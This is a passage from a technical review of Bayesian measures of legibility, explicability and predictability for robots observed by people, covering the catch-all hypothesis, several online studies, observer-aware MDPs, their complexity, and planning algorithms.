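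By contrast, explicability does not depend on whether one explicit hypothesis or several support the behaviour. After the shared corridor, the manager is evenly split between coffee and mail, and after the turn to the coffee side she is nearly sure of coffee, yet the two behaviours are almost equally explicable. An agent that maximises explicability therefore has no reason to reveal its goal. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) simulates such an agent with three possible goals. The agent goes straight to a place consistent with all three, which quickly lowers the observer's belief that it is acting randomly but does not identify its goal.

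Priors also affect explicability. Suppose a behaviour has probability 0.9 on a rubbish run, 0.25 under M0, and zero on any other errand the manager has thought of. If her prior is 0.005 for a rubbish run and 0.02 for M0, the behaviour's explicability is only 0.47. A rubbish run would explain the behaviour well, but its prior is so low that she finds it about as hard to believe as a fault.

### Three online studies

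*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, reports tests of these properties with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The 2021 paper omits the results, describes the studies as preliminary and recommends further validation.

The first study tested whether better alternatives make the same plan more surprising. People saw two office maps side by side, nearly identical except that one allowed more routes to the goal. They rated the robot's route on each map from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Half of the survey forms reversed the order of the maps. The researchers also asked people which route they had expected and kept only the 22 of 34 who described a straight line.

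The average surprise was 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from few people. Showing the maps together may also have contributed, because people could see that the choice of routes was the main thing that had changed and may have inferred that their ratings should change as well. The prediction itself is also uncertain, because people found the route very surprising on both maps, and the framework doesn't always predict an increase in surprise for a route that is less likely under the explicit hypothesis than under M0.

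In the second study, each person saw only one map, showing the opening of a route that could lead to both coffee and mail or to coffee alone. The instructions mentioned coffee, mail and the possibility of some other task. Arrows on certain squares and a ban on revisiting squares kept the number of possible routes small enough for the researchers to calculate explicability. There were two equally likely routes to each goal and about 23 possible routes overall. The opening on the first map was consistent with nine of the 23 and the opening on the second with five, so their probabilities under M0 were 0.39 and 0.22.

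The paper gives the priors as 0.445, 0.445 and 0.01, which add up to 0.90 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the result, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between them. For the first map,

explicability = (0.445 × 0.5 + 0.445 × 0.5) / (0.445 × 0.5 + 0.445 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.39) = 0.991.

The explicability for the second map is 0.990. If the framework is right, people should be about equally surprised by the two openings. On a seven-point scale of surprise, the 32 people who saw the opening with two possible goals averaged 2.22, and the 31 who saw the one with a single goal averaged 1.87 (p = 0.4).

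The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, but a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. If the test was two-sided, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.2 points, so the true difference could be zero, or more than a point on a seven-point scale. To show that the two are nearly equal, they would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and recruit enough people to rule out one that large.

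The third study tested whether an inexplicable route is also illegible. Each person saw the opening of one route and guessed the robot's goal. On one map the robot headed sensibly for the coffee. On the other it went so far right that it could no longer reach the mail, because it couldn't move backwards or revisit a square. A closed-world observer would be certain the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers counted said its goal was neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the sensible route, 28 correctly named coffee.

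This difference is far too large to be explained by the small samples, but its cause is less clear. The researchers told people that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a rubbish bin to the maps, with one such object in the direction of each route. Somebody who saw the robot go the wrong way for coffee could easily have concluded that it was going to the bin or the plant. She would then have added a new explicit hypothesis, which is different from doubting everything she had thought of. The researchers asked only for the goal, so the results don't show which of the two happened.

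The study also had no comparison group without the hint and the extra objects. It therefore shows that people readily abandon the listed goals when they have reason to think there are others, but not how often they would do so unprompted, which a designer would need to know to choose a prior for M0. Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers believed more strongly that a movement was heading for neither goal when it was wildly exaggerated, but they too were prompted, by a direct question about that possibility.

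### How soon doubt takes over

The manager thinks M0 more likely than all the explicit hypotheses together when

P(M0) × P(prefix | M0) > Σ P(h) × P(prefix | h), where the sum is over the explicit hypotheses.

Both factors on the left are hard to determine. In the office example, coffee and mail equally share the probability not assigned to M0. Small changes in M0's prior greatly affect the detour but have almost no effect on the turn to the coffee side.

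| Prior of M0 | Legibility of C | Legibility of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

A prior on M0 of about one in ten thousand is enough to stop the detour from being the most legible opening, so the robot can avoid the detour here without an accurate estimate of the prior. But it needs an accurate estimate to predict how worried the manager will be if it has to take the detour anyway, perhaps because the other corridors are blocked. Priors of 0.001 and 0.02 might both seem reasonable, yet after the detour they put her belief in M0 at 0.33 and 0.91 respectively.

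The other factor depends on how many traces are possible. Suppose there is one explicit hypothesis, M0 has a prior of p, and N traces are possible. If hardly any other trace comes close to the best one, doubt takes over when the robot's trace costs more than the best trace by about

[ln N + ln((1 − p) / p)] / β.

With β = 1 and p = 0.02, this is 7 units of cost for 23 possible traces, 11 for a thousand and 18 for a million. A manager in a large building would therefore tolerate much more wasted effort than one in a small building, only because a random robot has more ways to wander. Real managers probably don't reason like this.

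If the robot can revisit squares, the number of possible traces may be infinite. If it is, M0 can't give every trace the same probability, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing their office robot to move only down, left and right, and never back to a square it has visited. Miura and Zilberstein, as well as Lepers and colleagues, instead have the unknown agent in M0 choose at random among the available actions at every step, which works for traces of any length.

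This version can handle the robot from the legibility example, which shuttled between two squares while a closed-world observer remained 98% sure of its goal. Because M0 has no costs, the wasted effort no longer cancels out and counts as evidence for M0.

Suppose the observer applies the noisy-rational model to each action, with β = 1 and priors of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Under M0, each of the four directions has a probability of ¼, so a particular round trip between the two squares has a probability of 1/16, or 0.063, compared with 0.042 for a robot heading for the true goal. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds of M0 against the true goal by 1.47. Explicability is 0.99 after the robot's two opening steps to the right, drops to 0.61 after ten round trips and falls below one half on the twelfth. With β = 2, it falls below one half on the third.

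The formula now gives the right result for the shuttling, but how long it takes to do so depends heavily on β. An observer who expects a noisy robot attributes wasteful behaviour to noise for longer. Doubt in this framework depends on M0's prior, how M0 spreads probability over behaviour, and β, and the online studies didn't measure any of them.

### What an unknown model could be

Philosophers of science call a hypothesis like M0 a *catch-all*. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive. This result is about three million times more probable for a careless kitchen than for a careful one, but she begins to suspect her test strips are contaminated.

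In their account, the catch-all means only that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. It covers every probability distribution that no explicit hypothesis provides, so it doesn't have a single likelihood. They also report that the philosopher Abner Shimony advised against giving it a numerical prior. Following that advice would leave explicability without a value, since explicability is one minus the posterior of M0. The fixed prior and the random agent are compromises that let a planner compute the score.

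A random agent is a poor stand-in for some of what M0 is meant to cover. Five positive tests have a probability of 1 in 32 if the strips give random results, but they are certain if the strips are contaminated. In the office, M0 assigns the same probability to a robot that goes straight to the rubbish bin and one that staggers about for the same number of steps. The manager would probably react to them differently, because the first looks like it has an errand she hadn't thought of and the second looks broken.

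According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, an observer who thinks of a new hypothesis should split it off from the catch-all and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old explicit hypotheses the same. Suppose the manager sees the detour, notices the bin and wonders about a rubbish run. She gives this hypothesis half of M0's prior of 0.02, and thinks a robot on a rubbish run would take this route with probability 0.9. Her belief in a rubbish run is then 0.75. The explicability of the detour rises from 0.09 to 0.79, although the robot has done nothing new. The legibility of its real goal, coffee, falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

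New hypotheses matter most when people see the same robot day after day. Sreedharan and colleagues define their scores for single encounters. For legibility and predictability, they suggest using the beliefs from one encounter as the priors for the next, but they warn that explicability needs more care. If the manager carried over her beliefs after the detour, she would start the next day with a probability of 0.91 on M0, and even the shared corridor would have an explicability of only 0.19. But people may well become less surprised when a robot repeats an odd action, because by then they have thought of a reason for it. A robot that relied on her old list of hypotheses would not account for this, and the framework doesn't yet include a way to infer which new hypothesis she has formed.

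## How the earlier definitions follow as special cases

Sreedharan and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of earlier work, so restoring the earlier assumptions should recover the earlier definitions. It does for legibility and predictability, but for explicability it does so only when the observer judges a plan by its cost.

### Legibility and predictability

The general legibility score reduces to Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 score under three assumptions: the manager gives M0, the possibility that all her hypotheses are wrong, a prior of zero; the robot's true model is one of her hypotheses; and those hypotheses differ only in the goal. The sum over hypotheses that share the true feature then has one term, P(G* | prefix), which their score averages over time with weights αᵢ. The designer gives early steps larger weights to reward a robot for revealing its goal quickly.

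The match is exact only for traces of equal length. Dragan and Srinivasa divide the weighted sum by the total weight, whereas the cost in the general framework is a plain sum. With weights that fall steadily to zero, the grid robot that stepped right first has a cost of 0.78. The robot that shuttled back and forth for twenty steps has a cost of 8.4, although its 2013 score is higher (0.97 against 0.95). Each extra step adds a little cost as long as the observer isn't completely certain, so the plain sum penalizes some wandering even without M0. To recover the 2013 score for traces of any length, the designer has to divide the weights by their total.

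Predictability needs a single explicit hypothesis that matches the agent's model, and again no M0. The general formula then reduces to P(completion | prefix, agent's model), which is the t-predictability of Fisac and colleagues. Setting every weight to zero except the one for step t selects the value of t, and spreading the weight over several steps gives the mix of values that Fisac and colleagues suggested. The printed formula uses priors where it needs posteriors, but this doesn't change the result here, because a single hypothesis has a probability of one both before and after the observation.

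### Explicability of a whole plan

Explicability needs M0 because, without it, a manager's single hypothesis would have probability 1 whatever the robot did, and every plan it allowed would score 1. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give her one explicit hypothesis, Mh, together with M0. They score only the complete plan by setting every weight except the last to zero.

Let ℓ be the probability of the trace under Mh and u its probability under M0. Bayes' rule gives

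E = P(Mh)ℓ / (P(Mh)ℓ + P(M0)u).

Dividing the top and bottom by P(Mh)ℓ gives

E = 1 / (1 + P(M0)u / (P(Mh)ℓ)).

If u is the same for every trace, E always rises with ℓ, so ranking plans by E or by ℓ gives the same order. Sreedharan and colleagues make the stronger claim that E is proportional to P(Mh)ℓ. This is incorrect because the denominator of E also contains ℓ, so it differs from plan to plan. For example, doubling ℓ cannot double a score of 0.9.

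Under the noisy-rational model, ℓ depends on the plan's extra cost Δ, the difference between its cost and the lowest cost in the observer's model. If ℓ* is the likelihood of the best plan, then ℓ = ℓ* × exp(−βΔ), and

E = 1 / (1 + K × exp(βΔ)), with K = P(M0)u / (P(Mh)ℓ*).

E therefore ranks plans as the cost difference does. The formula also contains a distance that *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) had already used to measure inexplicability. This distance is exp(Δ), or infinity if the plan would fail in the observer's model. With β = 1, E is 1 / (1 + K × distance), so an infinite distance gives an explicability of zero.

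The scales are very different, however. In this example β = 1, M0 has a prior of 0.02, u is 0.01 and ℓ* is 0.98:

| Extra cost Δ | Distance exp(Δ) | Explicability E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 0.03 |

As the extra cost grows, E hardly changes at first, then drops steeply and levels off near zero, while the distance grows exponentially. The two measures can therefore give different rankings when a planner averages over several tasks. Suppose one layout of a building leaves the robot with extra costs of 0 and 10 on its two tasks, and another leaves it with 9 on both. The average distance is lower for the second layout (8,103 against 11,014), but the average explicability is higher for the first (0.59 against 0.37). A few very odd plans can dominate an average distance. In one of Kulkarni and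 colleagues' simulated test domains, the average distance before any redesign was 3,572, with a standard deviation of 12,044.

The ranking by cost also depends on u being constant. Some planners use an M0 that picks at random among the available actions at each step, which makes longer traces less probable under M0. If there are b actions available at each step and each step costs 1, an extra step divides u by b and ℓ by exp(β). The longer plan is less explicable only if exp(β) is greater than b. With two actions per step and β = 0.5, an extra step halves u but divides ℓ by only 1.65, so the longer plan gets the higher score. A designer who wants E to agree with the cost difference therefore can't choose M0 and the likelihood independently.

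### The yes-or-no version

As β grows towards infinity, the manager expects only optimal plans. If there are m of them in her model, each has a likelihood of 1/m and every other plan has a likelihood of zero. E is then exactly zero for any suboptimal plan. For an optimal one it is

E = 1 / (1 + P(M0) × m × u / P(Mh)).

If M0 covers the same traces as Mh, then m × u is at most 1, because the m optimal plans are among the traces that share M0's probability. E therefore lies between P(Mh) and 1, or between 0.98 and 1 with the priors above. This matches the definition under which a plan is explicable if it belongs to the expected set, except that E is slightly below 1 for a plan in the set.

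At β = 0, Mh is itself a random agent, so ℓ equals u. Every plan then has an explicability of 0.98, the prior of Mh, because no plan can surprise a manager who expects random behaviour.

### Definitions that the framework does not recover

Sreedharan and colleagues say that earlier measures are special cases of theirs, but for explicability they derive only the yes-or-no and cost-based versions. Two other definitions don't follow from the noisy-rational model.

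One is the set of plan distances that Kulkarni and colleagues used in 2016. In the earlier example, a robot went the wrong way round a building at an extra cost of 1. If it had gone the expected way and paused for one step, its extra cost and E would be the same, but its action distance from a ten-step expected plan would be 0.09 instead of 1.

The other is the score based on action labels in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, by Zhang and colleagues. A plan with one unexplained action out of four scores 0.75, and adding four sensible actions raises the score to 0.875. The wasted cost is the same for both plans, so the longer one should not get a higher E. The labelling method also includes no hypothesis about the robot to which Bayes' rule could assign a probability.

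Sreedharan and colleagues leave the choice of likelihood open, so a designer could make ℓ fall exponentially with a plan distance instead of with cost. E would then rank plans by that distance. But this would only write the old measure into the likelihood, and would not explain why an agent would choose plans this way. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a set of expected plans only stands in for the observer's understanding of how the robot produces its behaviour. They point out that researchers who try to make a plan more explicable correct the observer's model and leave her to work out the new expected plans.

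Scores learned from people may also reflect their preferences, which E leaves out. The 2018 preprint of Chakraborti and colleagues' survey warns that people who label a robot's actions may report what they would like it to do instead of what they expect. For example, someone may not want a robot to vacuum at night yet fully expect it to. The survey describes both labelling studies as "noticeably susceptible" to this problem, although it shares several authors with them.

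### One vocabulary for several quantities

Some of the apparent disagreement between the older definitions comes from inconsistent terminology. Chakraborti and colleagues tried to resolve this in the 2019 version of their survey. Their taxonomy describes each measure by what the observer believes about the agent's planning problem, which solutions she considers reasonable, and what she can see. A prefix is explicable if at least one completion solves the problem in both the agent's model and hers. It is more predictable when it leaves fewer such completions, and more legible when it leaves fewer possible goals.

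These counts correspond to the Bayesian scores for an observer who expects optimal plans. If an optimal prefix leaves n equally good completions, each has probability 1/n, so predictability is highest when the fewest completions remain. Likewise, legibility is highest when the fewest goals remain, provided the goals have equal priors and the prefix begins the same share of the optimal plans for each remaining goal.

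The taxonomy is less consistent about plans that start strangely. According to its text, a predictable plan can be inexplicable, since a robot may start strangely and then have only one way to continue. But its formula for predictability includes the condition for explicability, so for an observer who accepts only optimal plans, a strange start leaves no completions to count. The Bayesian version avoids this problem because it takes the prefix as given, which is why the detour in the office could have an explicability of 0.09 and a predictability of 1.00.

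The two measures agree before the robot has moved, because the completion is then the whole plan. For an observer who knows the robot's model, the probability of that plan is ℓ, the same likelihood that determines E. Dragan and Srinivasa's "predictability", here called expectation match, is exp(−C), which is ℓ with β = 1 and without normalization. It therefore has the form of noisy-rational explicability with a known goal, although Chakraborti and colleagues list it under predictability. Both classifications are defensible for a complete plan.

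MacNally and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, call a plan "transparent" if it conveys the agent's goal, a property that Chakraborti and colleagues identify with legibility. Zhang and colleagues write of Dragan and Srinivasa's work that "legibility there is analogous to predictability in ours". The analogy has some basis, because Zhang and colleagues' labellers infer upcoming tasks from actions, much as an observer infers a goal. But the labellers already know the robot's overall goal, so the predictability score measures how well they foresee the next part of the plan.

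| Author | Word used | Quantity | Assumptions about the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Legibility | Probability of the true goal, weighted towards early steps | Several goals, including the true one; no M0 |
| Dragan and Srinivasa | Predictability | exp(−C) for the whole trajectory | Knows the goal; no M0 |
| MacNally and colleagues | Transparency | How clearly a prefix conveys the goal | Several goals; shares the rest of the agent's model; expects optimal plans |
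| Fisac and colleagues | t-predictability | Probability of the actual completion after t actions | Knows the goal and the agent's model; no M0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Explicability | Share of actions with a task label | Knows the goal; her model is unknown to the robot |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predictability | Share of steps at which she foresees the next task | Same as for their explicability |
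| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2016 | Explicability | Score learned from plan distances | One model, possibly wrong; expects optimal plans |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020 | Inexplicability | Exponential of the cost difference | One model, possibly wrong; expects optimal plans |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | All three words | Probabilities from one set of beliefs | Several hypotheses, plus M0 |

The 2019 taxonomy also stated that no known work had yet considered legibility together with the other two measures. The older definitions made this hard because each assumed a different observer.

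### When people see the same robot again

All these definitions concern a single encounter. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that a robot will have less need to be explicable as people get used to its quirks. They don't expect the same for legibility and predictability. Even someone who understands a robot perfectly still needs to know which of two bottles it is about to pick up.

Kulkarni and colleagues' 2020 paper gives this fading a simple form, in which each repetition of an odd plan counts for γ times as much as the one before. Over T encounters, the total is the score for the first one multiplied by

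(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, ten encounters count as much as 6.5 first encounters, fifty count as much as 9.9, and no number of encounters counts as more than ten.

The paper uses this to decide when the robot's surroundings are worth changing. In one simulation, a robot waiter can't fit between two tables. The customers don't know this, so its detour seems odd to them. The restaurant can put up barriers that make the gap look closed. With the weights in the example, the planner used no barriers if customers would see the robot once, but two if they might see it ten times, which made the detour look entirely reasonable.

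More repetition can make such changes less worthwhile. In a simulated delivery task, the changes made the robot's plans easier to understand but also longer. The robot had to carry out the longer plan every time, while the observer's surprise faded with repetition. For fifty repetitions, the planner made no changes at any of the four weights on inexplicability tested.

The value of γ and the idea that surprise fades towards zero are both assumptions. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), provide some evidence against the second. They showed 25 people videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. Before and after the videos, participants saw three possible movements for a reach and picked the one they expected. They chose HERB's real movement 62% of the time before the videos and 77% after. They also rated the movement as more expected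 and less surprising afterwards. Another 24 people watched a less natural style of reaching, in which HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less. Their accuracy rose from 34%, about chance, to 48%.

Showing other groups 21 or 29 examples of the less natural style did not raise final accuracy further. In the first study, people also got no better at judging reaches to the two places left out of the training. These results suggest that odd behaviour can remain partly unexpected for a long time, at least when it involves an arm with many joints. However, the training took place in a single session, and months of working beside a robot might improve people's accuracy more.

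Familiarity with a robot's movements may also make people less careful. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought safe. After watching it move, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and eight of them were then too close.

Discounting also leaves out the new hypotheses that may explain why surprise fades, such as that the robot waiter can't fit through the gap between the tables. The two accounts should differ if the robot's behaviour changes. If it goes straight between the tables, an observer who has decided that it can't fit should be astonished, while one who has merely stopped noticing the long way round should not mind.

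### When the observer expects signals

The framework also rules out a manager who excuses odd movements as signals meant for her. Sreedharan and colleagues note that including such a manager would keep M0 but add another level of reasoning, because she would have to consider what the robot believes about her beliefs.

The office example can show how much depends on that extra level. Suppose the manager gives a prior of 0.44 each to an ordinary coffee run and an ordinary mail run, and 0.02 to M0. She divides the remaining 0.10 equally between a coffee run and a mail run by a robot programmed to signal its errand. She also thinks that such a robot treats her as a closed-world observer. On a coffee run it would then choose the long detour, which is the most legible opening for an observer without doubts. When she sees the detour, her probability for coffee is

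(0.44 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1) / (0.44 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.25) = 0.91.

Without the signalling hypotheses, it was 0.09. But if she thinks the robot knows that she might suspect a fault, she would expect it to signal by turning to the coffee side, the most legible opening for an open-world observer. A signalling robot would then never take the detour, so her probability for coffee falls to 0.08. Whether she sees the detour as a clear signal or a probable malfunction therefore depends on what she thinks the robot believes about her.

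This kind of reasoning has no natural stopping point and quickly becomes hard to compute. Sreedharan and colleagues still think a limited amount of it is worth studying for robots that communicate, since communication works best when people expect the robot to have a model of them. Such reasoning could also change one of the taxonomy's conclusions. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a plan is never predictable if it relies on an action meant to explain the robot's behaviour, because an observer can't foresee that action. But an observer who expected the robot to explain itself might well foresee it.

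## Planning for an observer's beliefs when outcomes are uncertain

Most of the planners described so far search for a single trace, which only works if the robot knows what each action will do. A robot whose wheels slip or whose gripper sometimes drops things has to choose a policy instead.

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a next state determined by chance. The reward and the probabilities of the next states depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the *observer-aware MDP* (OAMDP) of Miura and Zilberstein, the reward can also depend on what an observer believes.

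### Rewards for beliefs

An OAMDP keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and adds three components:

- a set of *types*, which are the observer's hypotheses about the agent's goal, intention or abilities;
- a belief function, which gives her probability for each type after any history of states and actions;
- a reward that depends on the state, the action and her current belief.

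The belief function can take any form, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Bayes' rule, one step at a time:

new belief in θ ∝ P(s′ | s, a, θ) × π(a | s, θ) × old belief in θ.

Here θ is a type, s′ is the state that follows s, and π is the policy the observer expects from an agent of type θ. As in the maze study by Baker and colleagues, π is the noisy-rational model applied to single actions. If the observer sees where the robot ends up but not which action it attempted, she sums over all the actions it might have attempted, so she can allow for the possibility that a step in an odd direction was a slip.

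The designer chooses the measure by choosing the reward. For legibility, the reward at each step is minus the Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true type. When the types are two possible goals, this distance is √2 times the probability she gives to the wrong one. With more goals, it also depends on how she divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. If she gives the true goal a probability of 0.5, the distance is 0.71 if one wrong goal gets all the rest, but 0.55 if five share it equally. An agent maximising this reward therefore gains by making her spread that probability more evenly over the wrong goals, even if she becomes no surer of the true one.

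For explicability, the types include the random agent M0. The reward is the negative of the observer's belief in M0, or equivalently the Bayesian explicability score minus one.

Predictability is harder to fit into this framework. Expectation match is easy to include, since an agent that maximises its ordinary task reward also maximises it. But t-predictability, the probability of the agent's actual completion, would need a separate type for every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

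In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell ARMS while the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. Each block it puts down has a one in ten chance of falling onto the table. The most efficient policy starts by unstacking the S, which is also a sensible start for RAMS. The most legible policy starts by stacking the R on the A, after which RAMS would take more work to finish than ARMS.

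Types can also describe abilities. Suppose the R has an unusual shape and the observer doubts that the robot can handle it. She thinks picking it up has an action cost of 3 for an incapable robot, instead of 1. A robot rewarded for looking capable picks up the R and puts it down again, just to show that it can. This reward doesn't stop the robot from repeating the demonstration, so Miura and Zilberstein suggest combining it with the explicability reward, since pointless repetition looks random.

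### Why the robot's past matters

The best action in an ordinary MDP depends only on the current state, but in an OAMDP two robots in the same state may need to act differently because the people watching them have seen different things.

Suppose a robot on a coffee run reaches a junction. On each of its last ten steps, it incurs a penalty equal to the probability the manager assigns to the wrong errand. It can go straight on, which gives her no information about the errand, or take a detour that carries an extra penalty of 2 and is nine times as likely on a coffee run as on a mail run.

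| How the robot reached the junction | P(coffee) at the junction | P(coffee) after the detour | Penalty saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the shared corridor | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4.0 | Detour |
| By the coffee side | 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.4 | Straight on |

A policy that depends only on the robot's position must select the same action in both cases, so its action is wrong in one of them.

If the observer is Bayesian, her current belief sums up everything in the history that affects her later beliefs. The robot can therefore plan without remembering its whole path, by treating the pair (state, belief) as the state of a larger MDP. This MDP is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number the robot might actually produce can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

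### An observer who only watches

A more general model already existed. In an *interactive POMDP*, several agents act at once, each may see only part of the situation, and each keeps beliefs about how the others think, including what they think about it. (POMDP stands for partially observable MDP.) Miura and Zilberstein prove that this model reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

1. The observer is passive: her only action is to do nothing.
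2. The agent knows how she forms her beliefs.
3. She sees every state and action.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The reward depends on the observer only through her beliefs.

The first assumption rules out much of what makes legibility useful. A manager who works out that the robot is fetching coffee may step aside, and a planner with a full multi-agent model could account for that benefit. It could also omit signals that would change nothing. An OAMDP rewards the belief itself, so the designer has to decide in advance how much that belief is worth.

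One of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems doesn't strictly satisfy this assumption. A self-driving car approaches a crosswalk and is meant to show a pedestrian that it has detected her. With legibility as its reward, the car brakes at once and keeps braking until it stops. In the simulation, the pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step whatever the car does, although a real pedestrian might well wait to see what the car does. Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge this, but think the assumption is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other way round.

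The second assumption is just as demanding. The agent is certain about the observer's priors and her β, and it never learns if it has misjudged them.

### How hard the planning problem is

The complexity results concern the *value problem*: given an OAMDP, a number of steps and a threshold, is there a policy whose expected total reward reaches the threshold? For a Bayesian observer, Miura and Zilberstein prove three things:

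- With a limited number of steps and policies that may use the whole history, the problem is in PSPACE, provided that a computer can evaluate the reward in polynomial space. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.
- The same problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. With the first result, this makes it PSPACE-complete.
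- If outcomes are certain and the policy may depend only on the current state, the value problem is NP-hard.

The first result also assumes that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem.

The proof of PSPACE-hardness starts from logical formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that…". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Chance sets the "for every" variables to true or false, and the agent sets the others. Each variable has its own type, for which setting that variable to false is impossible. If the variable is set to false, the observer's belief in that type drops to zero and stays there. By the end, her belief records every choice, and the reward is 1 if those choices make the formula true. A policy with value 1 therefore exists exactly when the formula is true, so any planner that could solve all OAMDPs quickly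 could also solve these logic problems quickly.

The paper's introduction describes the NP-hardness result as covering policies without memory "or" problems without chance, but the theorem requires both restrictions. The broader statement is probably still right, because the agent in the proof's construction never faces the same decision twice, so memory wouldn't help it.

Interactive POMDPs are harder still, and researchers generally believe their complexity is doubly exponential. Ordinary POMDPs, like OAMDPs, are PSPACE-complete, so a translation from OAMDPs to POMDPs must exist, but Miura and Zilberstein see no obvious direct one and don't think a translation would be useful in practice.

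They tested two algorithms on the maze, the blocks and the car. AO\* is an exact search, and UCT estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures, concentrating on actions that have done well so far. Limited to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO\* failed to solve the legibility problem in the maze and the problem in which the car tries to show that it has noticed the pedestrian. It did better with the blocks, where it could rule out much of the search early. UCT ran up to 100,000 simulations per problem. It improved on the agent's ordinary optimal policy in every problem except explicability in the maze, where the ordinary policy was already the most explicable. These experiments measured the modelled observer's beliefs, and no people took part.

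UCT eventually finds the best policy, but there is no guarantee of how good its answer is when it stops. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) offers two algorithms with theoretical guarantees. Grid-VI adapts *value iteration*, the textbook method for MDPs, which guesses the value of every state and repeatedly improves each guess using the values of the states that can follow. Because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, Grid-VI works with a regular grid of them. With steps of 0.1, the grid has 11 beliefs per state for two goals and 1,001 for five. Grid-RTDP uses the same grid but concentrates on promising states, which it finds with heuristic estimates. In the paper's tests, Grid-RTDP's *anytime performance*, or how good its policy is whenever it has to stop, was comparable to that of the existing approach without guarantees.

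The best achievable reward can also differ sharply between nearly identical beliefs, so it is risky to estimate one belief's value from another's. For example, a manager who gives coffee a one-in-a-million probability can change her mind if she sees the robot do something it could not do on a mail run, but no observation can change her mind if she starts at exactly zero. Because of these jumps, Lepers and colleagues store a separate value for each belief their planner reaches.

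### An observer who sees only part of the behaviour

Lepers and colleagues relax the assumption that the observer sees everything. In their model, the robot may pass through areas the observer can't see, and she may miss it even when it is in view. The robot knows what she has seen, so it can still work out what she believes.

They also replace the fixed type with a *target variable*, which can change at every step. It may be the robot's goal, its next action, or a fact about the building. In one example, the robot tries to let the observer know that two doors are unlocked. She can't see the doors, so the robot takes a longer route and reappears somewhere it could only have reached through both.

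A changing target gives a measure of predictability that suits uncertain outcomes. At each step, the observer predicts the next action or the next state by choosing the one she thinks most likely. The reward is minus the probability that her prediction is wrong. If two actions tie for most likely and the robot takes one of them, the reward is −0.5. She doesn't have to predict all of the robot's remaining steps, which may depend on chance.

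In this model, the observer also learns from not seeing the robot. Lepers and colleagues (AAMAS 2025) describe a maze with three possible goals and a single row of visible cells. A robot heading for the middle goal would normally cross that row in the middle. A robot heading for the left goal avoids the middle cell, and its absence there lowers the observer's belief in the middle goal before she has seen the robot at all. In another maze, the robot can reach the left goal by a short path or by a longer one with more visible cells. It takes the short path if the observer always sees it when it is in a visible cell, and the longer path if she sees it there only half the time.

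The experiments compare the observer-aware robot with a shortest-path robot and with the noisy-rational robot the observer expects. Each move costs 0.01, and with the settings used, the observer's model corresponds to a β of 1 per move. In the table, values closer to zero are better, and the extra moves are estimated from the reported task costs.

| Task | Observer-aware | Shortest path | Noisy-rational | Extra moves over shortest path |
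|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 | 2 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 | 8 |
| Legibility, seen half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 | 2 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 | 0 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 | 0 |
| State predictability | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 | 4 |

Lepers and colleagues emphasise the large improvement over the noisy-rational robot, but that robot also wastes moves. The shortest-path robot is a tougher comparison, and against it the gains in legibility are only 7% to 13%. The gains in predictability are much larger, and for actions they require no extra moves, because the robot only has to pick the right one of several equally short paths.

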